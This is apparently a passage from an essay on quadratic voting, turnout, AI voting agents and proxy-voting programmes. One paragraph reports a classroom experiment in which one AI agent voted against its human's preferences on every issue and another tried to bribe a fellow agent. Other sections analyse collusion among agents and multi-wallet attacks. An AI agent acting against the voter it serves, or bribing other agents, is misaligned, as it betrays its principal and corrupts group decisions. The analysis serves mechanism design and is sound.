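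$$p\,u\,v - v^2$$

Buying more votes adds benefit at the rate pu and cost at the rate 2v, so the voter should stop where the two are equal, at v = pu/2. If p is 1 in 100, someone with $400 at stake buys two votes and someone with $800 at stake buys four. As long as p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

Only quadratic pricing leads voters to buy votes in proportion to how much they have at stake. At a flat price, anyone who valued a vote at more than its price would keep buying, and everyone else would buy none. If v votes cost v³, a voter with four times as much at stake would buy only twice as many.

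### The efficiency theorem and its critics

In reality, p depends on how many votes everybody buys. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) model this case with two options and N voters who pay with money. Each voter knows only their own stake, which is drawn independently from a known distribution with upper and lower limits. Nobody coordinates, and the payoff changes gradually when the totals are nearly level. Lalley and Weyl prove that in every equilibrium where voters with equal stakes buy equal numbers of votes, the expected loss from choosing the wrong option, as a share of what is at stake, shrinks to zero as N grows.

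Most voters in these equilibria buy votes almost in proportion to their stakes. Exceptions can appear when one side has more at stake on average. The majority then buys so few votes that a single extreme opponent could buy enough to outvote everyone else. The chance that the electorate contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so the risk is small in a city but not in a committee of ten.

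A common objection to buying votes with money is that $100 means less to a rich person, who would therefore buy more votes for the same strength of feeling. Equal budgets of voice credits avoid this. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* that the efficiency result carries over to fixed budgets in large electorates. That seems too optimistic, because unspent credits are worthless in their model. Someone who barely cares about anything will spend as many credits as someone who cares intensely about everything, so the votes show only how much each voter cares about one issue relative to another.

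The rising price of quadratic votes can also push better-informed voters towards abstaining. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a result by Benhaim and colleagues that this can happen among voters who want the same thing but differ in how much they know. The group then makes worse decisions than it would if votes were proportional to spending.

### What agents could improve

People are bad at estimating p, and agents could help. In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) considers voters whose estimates vary at random. When the two sides are evenly balanced, estimates with a standard deviation of half their average cause an efficiency loss of about 5%, where 0% means always choosing the better option and 100% means always choosing the worse one. Agents that shared a good forecast would avoid most of this loss.

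Agents would also reduce a bias towards the underdog. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so supporters of the side that is behind think the race is closer than it is and buy too many votes. The resulting loss is never more than 5% in Weyl's examples.

If ordinary voters overestimate their chance of deciding the result, they buy more votes, which makes it harder for an extremist to outvote them. Agents that estimate this chance accurately would remove this protection. Weyl's results are approximations rather than full proofs, but the mechanism is plausible.

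Judging how strongly a voter feels about each issue is harder than forecasting. Someone who rates ten issues separately can call all of them very important, but a budget makes them choose. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) cites studies by Quarfoot and by Cheng in which quadratic-style surveys measured people's preferences more accurately. An agent could ask about similar trade-offs in conversation, such as whether its voter would give up longer library hours to keep a bus route, and then do the arithmetic for a hundred issues at once.

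There is little evidence yet that agents can spend voters' credits well. The closest test is the Aarau budget vote in *Generative AI voting*, where residents also had a fixed number of points to divide and the agents did little better than guessing. In *break my instrument before i run it*, the developer of a simulation with quadratic ballots reports looking for a published account of what predicts whether a language model will spend nine credits on one issue, and not finding one.

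Pecerskis and Smirnovs (2026), in *Mixture-of-Models*, had three small language models vote on each other's answers under a quadratic rule. None of the models represented a human voter. Each had 100 points to divide among its peers' solutions, and each allocation counted as the square root of its points. Accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 53.9% to 80.0%, but the models also read each other's criticism over several rounds, so the gain can't be attributed to the voting rule alone.

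*Training AI to Govern for Us*, from Free Systems, describes a classroom experiment in which students sent agents to a mock legislature with tokens to spend. One agent voted against its human's preferences on every issue. Another tried to bribe an agent that already agreed with it.

### Spending on the close issues

For example, a voter might have 25 credits and care about two issues with intensities 3 and 4. The sincere ballot is three votes on the first issue and four on the second, which uses 3² + 4² = 25 credits.

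An agent trying to get the best result also considers p_j, the chance that a vote on issue j is decisive. With a budget of B credits, it maximizes the sum of p_j·u_j·v_j, and the answer is

$$v_j = \sqrt{B}\;\frac{p_j u_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k (p_k u_k)^2}}$$

If a vote on the first issue is three times as likely to be decisive as a vote on the second, the two issues get weights of 9 and 4 instead of 3 and 4. The agent then buys about 4.6 votes on the first issue and 2.0 on the second, spending about 21 of the 25 credits on the issue its voter cares about less.

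When every agent does this, quadratic voting starts to resemble majority voting. Suppose three voters with these intensities support the first proposal, and two opponents, who care about little else, would each sincerely cast 4.8 votes on the first issue and 1.4 on the second. If everyone votes sincerely, the proposal loses by 9.6 votes to 9. If all five agents estimate that the first issue is three times as likely to be close, the supporters cast a total of 13.7 votes on it and the opponents only 10.0, because the opponents were already spending nearly all their credits there. The proposal then passes, even though the opponents have more at stake by quadratic voting's own measure.

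Something similar happens with candidates. If each voter in the 100-voter example has 25 credits to spend for or against any candidate, sincere ballots could elect any of the three, depending on how much each group likes its second choice. If the agents expect a close race between A and C, each spends half its credits for one of them and half against the other, casting about 3.5 votes each way. B gets no votes, even from its own supporters, and ends with zero. C wins with a total of 71, and A has minus 71.

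But B is now in second place. If the agents respond to that result, they treat the race as C against B, and B wins and keeps winning in later rounds. Georgescu and colleagues prove that voters can sometimes gain by abandoning their favourite under quadratic voting, as they can under plurality. In this example, though, the votes against A and C allow B, the Condorcet winner, to recover.

Georgescu and colleagues also show that a program that knows the other ballots can quickly work out whether a voter would gain by changing their own. For a budget of B credits, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of options and with B√B. A hundred options and 100 credits take around ten million steps, which is trivial for a computer.

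People already save credits this way without agents. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House used quadratic voting to decide which bills to fund (The Colorado Sun, 2019). They had about $40 million for more than 100 bills that would cost over $120 million in total. The year before, each member had picked 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called "this big blob" of bills with similar totals. Quadratic voting, done anonymously on a computer, ranked the bills more clearly, with a bill on equal pay at the top.

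Two of the session's most important measures, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, did less well. Hansen thought members hadn't wanted to waste votes on bills that were certain to get money anyway. Party leaders could correct for this because they still had a lot of influence over the final list. If the count had been final and every member's agent had reasoned the same way, a bill that everyone considered safe could have lost.

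The Colorado vote doesn't show that quadratic voting chose better bills, because neither the group that used it nor the Senate Democrats, who ranked their favourites instead, tried both methods. Senator Rachel Zenzinger considered ranking a simpler way to reach a similar outcome.

### Agents that count each other's gains

So far each agent has served one voter. Now suppose that n voters would each gain u from the same proposal, and their agents count the whole group's gains. Each agent treats the proposal as worth nu, so it buys

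$$v = \frac{p\,n\,u}{2}$$

votes, which is n times as many as before. There are n agents, so the group's total is n²pu/2. Ten voters who would have bought one vote each now buy ten each, or 100 in all, and it would take 100 equally concerned opponents acting separately to match them.

Each voter's credit budget eventually limits this. Each of the ten voters spends 100 credits instead of one. If 100 credits is the whole budget, agents for a group of 20 can buy only 10 votes per voter instead of 20, so the group gets 200 votes instead of 400. Once voters reach the budget limit, a group's influence grows only in proportion to its size.

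Human groups have trouble keeping such a bargain because each member would rather let the others buy the votes. Weyl estimates the effect in an electorate the size of California's, based on the state's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. If nobody expected a conspiracy and its members kept their word, between three and seven people with extreme stakes could do serious damage. If members stayed only when they benefited, the group would need nearly 100 people. If other voters expected the group and bought more votes in response, it would need about a thousand.

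Agents weaken these barriers. A developer can program them to keep the bargain, and one provider could serve far more than a thousand voters. The same problem could arise without anyone intending a conspiracy, if a developer wanted its agents to take its other users' interests into account. The agents would then count the gains of those users and ignore everyone else's. If they weighed everyone's gains equally, they would all support the option with the larger total benefit.

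Coordination helps even when every voter would already spend a full budget. If two voters with 100 credits each support different projects and vote separately, each project gets ten votes. If both voters instead spend 50 credits on each project, each project gets about 14.1 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes this gain, a factor of √2, in a funding programme run by the blockchain network Optimism, where voters can't split their votes among many accounts. A group of n voters who each support a different project could multiply its votes by √n by splitting their credits evenly across all n projects.

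Even voters who disagree can save credits by cancelling their votes against each other. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, five voters cast 7, 5 and 1 votes for an option and 9 and 1 against it. This uses 157 credits and produces a net total of 3 votes in favour. If they cancel opposing votes, two of them can produce the same total by casting 2 and 1 votes in favour, which uses 5 credits. Under a fixed budget, the group can use the remaining 152 credits against everyone else on other options.

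### One person with ten accounts

A person with several accounts can get more votes for the same credits without partners. Ten votes cost 100 credits from one account, but only 10 credits if the person buys one vote from each of ten accounts. Spreading the full 100 credits evenly over ten accounts buys 31.6 votes.

This is a particular problem for online organisations that give votes to cryptocurrency wallets rather than people. Under quadratic voting, a wallet with w tokens gets √w votes. Opening and using each extra wallet costs c tokens in fees, so a wallet yields √w/(w + c) votes per token spent, which is highest when w equals c. An attacker therefore does best by putting c tokens in every wallet, which gives 1/(2√c) votes per token however many tokens they have. Voting power is again proportional to wealth, except for honest people who use one wallet.

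Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, calculated what an attacker would have had to spend to match all the votes cast in 50 real votes at five organisations. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the average cost was $302.6 million with one vote per token, but about $75,000 under quadratic voting with the money spread over many wallets. The same money in a single wallet would have bought 1/259 of the votes needed. These calculations assume that nobody notices the attack and turns out to vote against it, but the gap is so large that quadratic voting would probably still have been cheaper to attack even if the estimates are far off.

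*Toward Web 4.0* warns that the problem becomes severe when AI agents can cheaply create accounts. An attacker can already open wallets with a simple script, so AI probably matters more where somebody checks whether account holders are real people.

### Identity checks and discounts

The most direct defence is to give each person one budget. Public elections already have voter rolls, while online organisations use services that scan people's bodies, examine their social connections or collect proofs of identity. Bennett and colleagues warn that people lose privacy, some can't or won't enrol, and others sell their credentials. Higher fees don't solve the problem because they only raise c, and waiting periods don't stop an attacker who prepares months ahead.

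Bennett and colleagues also suggest requiring a second majority, counted with one vote per token. This would block the $75,000 attack, but it would restore much of the largest holders' power, which quadratic voting was supposed to reduce.

Identity checks can't stop the agents of ten real people from working together. Georgescu and colleagues recommend ballots so secret that nobody can prove how they voted, which makes it hard to buy votes or enforce a trade. But a company that fills in the ballots on both sides of a trade doesn't need proof. A rule that punished all coordination would also punish ordinary politics. A commenter in *quadratic voting and collusion* points out that the Teamsters union's alliance with the civil rights movement was open and legal, and deceived nobody.

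Quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting, has produced the most practical experience with this problem. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). Donors give c_i each to a project, and a matching fund raises the project's total to

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

Ten donations of $1 therefore become $100, while one donation of $10 stays at $10. The proposal recommends auditing small groups that attract large sums and imposing heavy penalties for fraud. It describes collusion as harder to deal with, because the system is also meant to build communities.

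Two project owners with $100 each can exploit the quadratic funding formula if each gives $50 to their own project and $50 to the other's. Each project then receives $200. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) calls this reciprocal backing and notes that an owner whose partner doesn't reciprocate loses $50. Agents that could commit to the exchange would remove that risk, but the profit shrinks when the matching fund is limited.

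Donors can distort the result without such a deal. Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding gives a project too much money if its donors also value each other's gains. They studied Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, usually with $50,000 to $200,000 in matching money per round. Six of the eight volunteer round managers they interviewed complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects too much.

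The alternative, connection-oriented quadratic funding, reduces the matching money for donors who belong to the same group. For every pair of groups, it adds up the donations from people who belong to one but not the other, multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. Before the fund scales the amounts to fit its budget, ten unconnected donors of $1 still attract $90 in matching money. If they form two separate groups of five, they attract $10, and if they all belong to one group, they attract nothing.

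Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they supported. After the change in late 2023, 32 of 38 rounds used the new formula or a mixture of the old and new ones, and those 32 distributed about $4 million. All eight managers thought the new formula divided the money better. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, and one complained that it penalized donors who had independently reached the same conclusion.

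That complaint would be even more serious for voting agents. An election office could treat everyone who uses the same provider as one group, which would limit the damage from agents that coordinate. But if half the city used one provider, those residents' votes would lose much of their weight even if every agent had faithfully reported a different person's opinion.

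## Turnout when voting costs the voter nothing

Voting takes time, and learning about the options takes more, so many people decide it isn't worth the trouble. A voting agent removes most of this effort. If people who now stay at home had agents voting for them, results might come closer to what everybody wants, although this depends on why they stayed at home and what mistakes their agents make.

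### The calculus of voting

In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, building on work by Anthony Downs, wrote the decision to vote as a sum:

$$R = pB - C + D$$

R is what a person gains by voting instead of staying at home. B is how much better off they are if their side wins, p is the chance that their vote is pivotal, and C is the cost of voting. D is the satisfaction they get from voting itself, such as from doing their duty or showing support for a party. A person votes if R is above zero.

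Suppose a voter values the right result at $10,000, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Then pB is a tenth of a cent. For almost anyone, the time it takes to vote is worth more than that, so D has to explain most of the turnout in large elections. Critics have long objected that D can explain any level of turnout after the fact. The formula is more useful for comparisons, since it implies that more people will vote when voting gets easier or the race gets closer.

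With an agent, the cost of voting (C) is close to zero, so an expected benefit of a tenth of a cent is reason enough to vote. The voter still has to set up the agent and ought to check its work, but one setup can cover hundreds of votes. The effect on the sense of duty (D) is harder to predict. Someone who votes out of duty may feel that the agent has done that duty for them, or that it remains undone.

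Agents will therefore probably raise turnout most where few people feel a duty to vote, such as in company meetings, online organisations and the little-known contests at the bottom of a ballot.

### Voting for 68 absent members

Suppose 70 members of a 100-member group favour a motion and 30 oppose it. If only 20% of the supporters vote but 60% of the opponents do, the motion fails by 18 votes to 14. If agents also voted on behalf of the 56 supporters and 12 opponents who stayed away, and voted as those members would have, the motion would pass by 70 votes to 30.

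| Who votes | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Only the members who turn up | 14 | 18 |
| Everyone, with agents that are wrong 25% of the time for both sides | 59 | 41 |
| Everyone, with agents that are wrong for 40% of absent supporters and no absent opponents | 48 | 52 |

In the second row, the supporters' agents cast 42 correct yes votes and 14 mistaken no votes, and the opponents' agents cast nine correct no votes and three mistaken yes votes. The motion passes comfortably despite the 17 wrong votes. In the third row, the agents cast about 22 mistaken no votes, and nothing offsets them.

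Unbiased agents would pass the motion on average even if they were right only 55% of the time. But if every error goes against the motion, agents that are right 71% of the time would only tie the vote.

The agents' errors could easily be one-sided. An agent that knows little about its voter might guess from how other members have voted. Opponents are 30% of the group but 56% of those who vote, so these guesses would lean towards no. The agents would then repeat the turnout bias they were supposed to correct.

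### Why people stay at home

It isn't obvious that the motion should pass. Suppose the effort of voting varies evenly among members, from none to a large amount, and every vote has the same chance, p, of being pivotal. A member with B at stake votes if the effort is less than pB, so the share of a group that votes is proportional to how much its members have at stake on average. If opponents turn out at three times the rate of supporters, they have three times as much at stake per person.

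If each supporter would gain $100 from the motion and each opponent would lose $300, the total gain is $7,000 and the total loss is $9,000, the same ratio as the 14 votes to 18. The motion fails, which leaves the group $2,000 better off than if it had passed. The cost of voting has roughly the same effect here as the rising price in quadratic voting, because it keeps people who don't care much from voting. Perfect agents voting for everyone would pass the motion by 70 to 30. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (2015) that, under certain conditions, voluntary and costly voting favours the side with more at stake in large elections.

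But the supporters may have stayed away because they work evenings and the group meets at seven. In that case low turnout isn't evidence of how much they care, and agents would correct an unfair result. Real absences probably come from both indifference and scheduling conflicts, and we can't separate the two using turnout figures alone.

Voting can also waste effort. Suppose two neighbours disagree about a proposal, and a coin toss settles ties. Each can raise their own chance of winning by 50 percentage points by voting, whatever the other does. If the effort of voting matters less to each of them than half of what they stand to gain, both will vote, and they will end up with the same coin toss as if both had stayed at home. Tilman Börgers's *Costly Voting* (2004) models this problem. In the model, when every voter is equally likely to favour either side, people vote more than is good for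 the group, and compulsory voting makes everyone worse off still. This is a reason to worry about compulsory voting, but not about agents, which would cast the same votes without taking up people's time.

### Leaving the vote to people who know more

In *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a different reason for abstaining, which applies even when voting is free and the voter cares about the result.

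A committee of two wants to hire a contractor only if the contractor is reliable. One member knows whether the contractor is reliable, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance. A coin toss settles ties. If the contractor is reliable, a yes vote from the uninformed member makes no difference, because the informed member's yes vote is enough. If the contractor is unreliable, the uninformed member's yes vote creates a tie, and the committee hires the contractor half the time. The committee therefore makes a bad hire 20% of the time overall if the uninformed member votes yes, and never if they abstain. Their yes vote can change the result only when it is wrong, even though yes is the better guess.

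Larger electorates usually contain partisans who vote the same way regardless of the facts. Some uninformed voters should then vote to cancel out the partisans, and the rest should abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that a large electorate that behaves this way almost always makes the choice it would have made with full information. Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey later found that people in laboratory elections behaved much as the theory predicts.

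A voter who skips the race for county surveyor may be making a sensible choice. An agent that fills in the race because the box was empty overrides that choice, and if it votes on a weak guess, it may make the result worse. An agent that studies the candidates has a stronger case for voting, because its voter is no longer uninformed. A useful standing instruction might be to leave a contest blank unless the agent has found good evidence about it.

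The argument holds only if voters want the same thing. A parent who wants a school to teach religion gains nothing by leaving the decision to better-informed parents who oppose it. The argument also depends on the voting rule. Under ranked-choice voting, even a well-informed voter who votes sincerely can get a worse result than by not voting, which is known as the no-show paradox.

### Artificial delegates

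Missed votes can do more harm in groups that vote repeatedly. Some rules for such groups, called perpetual voting rules, give more influence to people who have lost earlier votes, so that a minority gets its way some of the time. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) used simulations to test how missed votes affect these rules and whether software can vote in place of absent members.

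One of the tested rules, Perpetual Consensus, gives every voter a starting weight of one. In each round, the option with the most weight wins. Everyone then gains one unit of weight, and the voters who backed the winner split a deduction equal to the total number of voters. If ten of 20 voters backed it, each loses two units, for a net loss of one. A voter who misses five rounds has no deductions and returns with a weight of six. That is the same weight as someone who voted and lost all five times, though the absent voter might have liked all five results.

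Each simulation had 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who made 50 decisions in a row. In every round they chose among five options, and each option had scores on five features such as cost or feasibility. A voter approved an option if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k x_k + \text{noise} > \tau$$

where x_k is the option's score on feature k, w_k is how much the voter cares about that feature, and τ is the voter's threshold. Voters typically approved about two options. The delegates never saw w or τ. They estimated them from the voter's past approvals and used the estimates to vote whenever that voter was away.

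Without delegates, Perpetual Consensus and a similar rule, Perpetual Quota, did worse on the main measures when voters were absent. Some voters went longer without a result they approved of, and influence became more unequal. Absences sometimes made ordinary approval voting fairer, because the minority could win a round if enough of the majority stayed away.

With delegates, both measures were close to those under full turnout. They stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half of the rounds, at which point the delegates had too few past votes to learn from. Under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, groups' shares of wins matched their sizes slightly less closely with delegates than with full turnout.

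These results probably overstate how well the delegates would perform. The simulated voters chose using the same kind of formula that the delegates were fitting, and their preferences never changed. Members of the majority and the minority were also equally likely to be away, unlike the supporters and opponents of the motion in the 100-member example. Shah and colleagues also checked whether delegates distorted the results, but they counted a round as a match if the winner was the same as under either full or partial turnout, so a delegate that failed to correct a skewed result would still pass.

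A bigger practical problem is that delegates need a person's past votes to learn from. They worked well for people who vote fairly often and miss some meetings, but someone who has never voted has no such record.

### Voting advice and turnout

Voters in public elections still have to cast their own ballots, so for now AI can only make choosing easier. Questionnaire sites such as StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat have done this for years, and researchers have studied whether using these sites makes people more likely to vote.

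Observational studies mostly find that voting advice websites increase turnout. In *Voting Advice Applications and Electoral Turnout* (2014), Kostas Gemenis and Martin Rosema compared users of these sites with otherwise similar non-users in a survey of the 2006 Dutch election. They attributed about 4% of reported turnout to the sites. But people who already intend to vote are more likely to look for advice, and a survey can't measure every difference between users and non-users.

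Randomized studies avoid this problem and find weaker effects. For *Do Online Voter Guides Empower Citizens?*, Simon Munzert and colleagues encouraged a random part of an online panel to use Wahl-O-Mat before Germany's 2017 election and tracked participants' web browsing to see who did. They found little sign that using it changed turnout. A 2021 meta-analysis by Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz found a positive effect on reported turnout across all studies, but a weaker one in experiments. Chatbots that help people choose may therefore do little to raise turnout on their own. An agent that also casts the vote would be a much larger change, and the closest existing example is in share voting.

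### Standing instructions to follow the board

Small investors who own shares directly vote at a rate of about 30%, compared with roughly 77% for institutions, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026). At Exxon Mobil, these investors hold nearly 40% of the shares but vote only a quarter of them, according to Davis Polk, the company's law firm.

Exxon responded with a retail voting programme, in which investors give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. American rules normally limit a proxy to one annual meeting. In September 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, told Exxon they would not recommend enforcement action against the programme. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) describes the safeguards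 the staff relied on. Only retail investors can join, and they have to opt in. They get a reminder every year, and they can leave the programme or override their instruction for any meeting.

Goldman Sachs and Tesla received similar letters on 28 and 29 September 2026, and the SEC's staff said any company could rely on Tesla's letter if it ran its programme the same way. Hunter explains that Goldman might want such a programme because in 2025 about a third of the votes cast went against $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, while the holders of about a quarter of its shares didn't vote.

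According to *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla's version lets investors vote with the board on everything, or on everything except contested director elections and major deals such as mergers. The programme casts their votes as soon as Tesla files its final proxy statement, before shareholders have received it, but investors can change any vote afterwards. Tesla also describes "hubs" run by brokers, where an investor could join many companies' programmes at once.

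None of this needs AI, because the instruction is simple enough for a spreadsheet to carry out. It requires no information about the investor, so unlike the artificial delegates, it also works for investors who have never voted before.

### Who gets the cheap vote

ExxonMobil's *Your shares, your say* (2025) presents the programme as a matter of fairness, because large investors have long had proxy advisors and automated voting while individuals have had to read everything themselves. The company calculates that voting on all 28,000 or so items at the 3,000 largest American companies in 2024, at five minutes each, would have taken a year of full-time work. Most people own shares in far fewer companies, but someone with shares in ten would still have had about 93 items and a day's work, which is more than most people would do for a handful of shares.

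Exxon also argues that its retail shareholders overwhelmingly support the board, and that when they don't vote, the board looks less popular than it is. Hunter agrees that individuals who vote tend to side with management.

Shareholder activists object that Exxon's programme offers a standing vote with management but none against it (As You Sow, *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote*, 2025). James McRitchie, an activist investor, wants shareholders to be able to set voting instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. The plaintiffs in City of Hollywood (2025), a shareholder lawsuit, call the programme "an unlawful entrenchment device".

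Cooley's *Crocodile Tears for Retail Investors* (2025) replies that anyone who distrusts a company's leaders that much can sell the shares. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to vote against everything, but a poor one to the shareholder McRitchie has in mind, who may be happy to own Goldman Sachs and still oppose $80 million in bonuses.

A hypothetical company has 100 shares, 40 held by retail investors and 60 by institutions. Retail investors vote 30% of their shares and institutions vote 77%, which are the usual rates. Holders of 60% of the institutional shares and 25% of the retail shares support a shareholder proposal that the board opposes.

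| What happens to the 28 absent retail shares | For | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes them | 30.7 | 27.5 | 53% |
| Faithful agents vote all of them | 37.7 | 48.5 | 44% |
| Only holders who agree with the board enrol | 30.7 | 48.5 | 39% |

Exxon has a point, because the proposal passes only when most retail investors don't vote. But the programme makes the proposal look less popular than it is, even though every enrolled share in the last row votes as its owner wants. This happens because the programme removes the effort of voting for only one side. A measure of fidelity covers only the votes that agents cast, so it misses this problem.

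People's views may also change after they enrol. An investor who joined when the company was doing well has to notice a bad proposal and act to stop their shares from being voted for it. In *From Persuasion to Enrollment* (2025), Debevoise describes the programme as turning passive holders into a "management-aligned voting bloc" and expects activists to struggle to persuade retail investors to override their instructions.

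In May 2026 the New York City comptroller's office asked Exxon's shareholders to add independent voting options to the programme. The proposal got 23.5% of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). If the board opposed it, as boards usually do, the programme automatically cast enrolled shares' votes against giving their owners more choice. Those votes probably didn't decide the result, because Hunter reports that retail voting programmes saw little use in the 2026 season.

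In guidance on 8 October 2026, the SEC's staff sided with companies on the main dispute, saying that companies don't have to offer instructions to vote against the board. With some conditions, companies may instead let investors follow a third party's recommendations. That third party could perhaps be a firm that runs AI voting agents, which would bring these programmes closer to what McRitchie wants, but only at companies that choose to allow it.

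As You Sow offers investors a voting service called As You Vote. It argues that the service differs from Exxon's programme because it applies to all companies and As You Sow does not vote in its own interest. The second claim is questionable because As You Sow also campaigns for shareholder proposals. Users of the service can review, change or reject the recommended votes, according to EconoTimes' *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices* (2026).

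### What investors pick from a menu

Vanguard, a large fund company, runs a programme called Investor Choice that lets investors in some of its index funds choose a voting policy. The fund follows that policy when it votes the investor's portion of the shares it holds. Vanguard (2026) reports that the number of participants rose from 82,000 in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026, and their assets from $9 billion to $151 billion. The table shows how participants' choices have changed, weighted by assets.

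| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Glass Lewis ESG (environmental, social and governance) | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | – | – | 23% | 22% |
| Mirror other shareholders | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Don't vote | 2% | 2% | – | – |

The board's recommendations are now the most popular choice, which supports the companies' claim about what retail investors want. But investors holding 62% of the assets chose something else, so a programme offering only the board option would not have reflected their preferences. Among investors with accounts at Vanguard itself, 38% of those under 30 picked the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80.

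Participating assets grew almost seventeenfold in the last year, so most of the money counted in the 2026 figures was new to the programme. The trend in the table therefore doesn't show that people changed their minds.

Investors have so far chosen a policy for less than 4% of the roughly $4 trillion the programme covers, although choosing takes only a few minutes. The calculus of voting predicts roughly this for people with tiny stakes and no sense of duty, for whom even a few minutes is too much. Investors might be just as indifferent to a free voting agent if they had to set it up themselves.

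### Funds that stop voting

While companies are trying to get more small investors to vote, the SEC has told index fund managers that they may vote less. In January 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, said that not voting "makes sense in many situations", according to Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026). The SEC issued formal guidance in December, in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. A manager and a client with a passive strategy, such as tracking an index, can agree that the manager won't vote at all, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on particular matters such as mergers. The manager must explain the arrangement fully, and the client must consent.

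Abstentions help companies reach a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be represented for a meeting to be valid. The guidance cites an estimate that about 3% of meetings would fail to reach one if index funds didn't take part.

*SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two further options in the guidance. In pass-through voting, fund investors state their preferences or pick a policy, as at Vanguard, and the fund splits its votes in proportion. More than 900 funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. In mirror voting, the fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders do.

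An index fund that abstains because it knows little about a company is doing what Feddersen and Pesendorfer recommend, as long as the other shareholders are better informed and want the same thing as the fund. Mirror voting relies just as heavily on the other shareholders. If the 68 absent members in the earlier example had mirrored the 32 who voted, turnout would have been 100% and the motion would have failed by 56 to 44, but those 32 would still have decided the result.

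Both options give more weight to everyone who still votes, including investors with standing instructions to follow the board. In the 100-share company, the institutions provided most of the support for the proposal. If index funds held half of the institutions' votes and stopped voting, support would fall from 53% to 48%, and the board would win without enrolling any retail investors.

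## Group judgement when many agents share one model

An index fund that abstains or copies the other shareholders' votes relies on those shareholders to decide well. The classic argument for trusting a group's vote is Condorcet's jury theorem, which works only if voters tend to make different mistakes. If shareholders delegate their votes to agents built on one model, those agents may all make the same mistakes.

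### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the theorem in 1785. An odd number of voters, n, choose between two options, one of which is better. Each voter picks the better option with probability p, and their errors are independent, so learning that one voter got it wrong tells you nothing about whether the others did. The chance that the majority is right is

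$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If p is above one half, P_n rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0, and a large group is almost certainly wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that voters don't all have to be equally accurate.

The theorem applies to questions with a better and a worse answer, such as whether a merger will raise the value of a company's shares, but not to pure differences of taste. In the 100-voter example, the supporters of A, B and C want different things, so no candidate is the correct answer. Many real ballots mix the two. Whether a school bond will pay for the promised classrooms is a question of fact, but whether the classrooms are worth a higher tax depends partly on what the voter cares about.

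### One model and 101 voters

If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Suppose a company then offers them a model that is right 75% of the time. Any voter who follows it becomes more accurate, but all the voters who follow it are right or wrong together.

| Voters who follow the model | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
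| 11 | 94% |
| 25 | 78% |
| All 101 | 75% |

With only 11 followers, the group makes nearly three times as many mistakes as before. When the model is wrong, the other 90 voters cast 54 correct votes and 36 wrong ones on average, and the 11 followers bring the wrong votes to 47. The better option then leads by only seven votes on average, and random variation makes it lose about 22% of the time. If the 11 had instead used 11 different advisers, each right 75% of the time and with independent errors, the group would have been right about 99% of the time.

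In a very large electorate, the majority's accuracy depends on the share of voters who follow the model. If fewer than a sixth do, the independent voters outvote its followers when it is wrong, and the majority is almost always right. If more than a sixth do, the majority is right only when the model is, which is 75% of the time. The general threshold is (2p − 1)/(2p), where p is the probability that an independent voter is right. On a hard question that independent voters get right only 52% of the time, the model decides the outcome once a little under 4% of the electorate follows it.

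Small committees can gain from sharing a model. Three independent members who are each right 60% of the time reach the right decision 65% of the time, and nine do so 73% of the time. Both committees would do better if everyone followed the model. Independent voting does slightly better than the model once a committee has 11 members.

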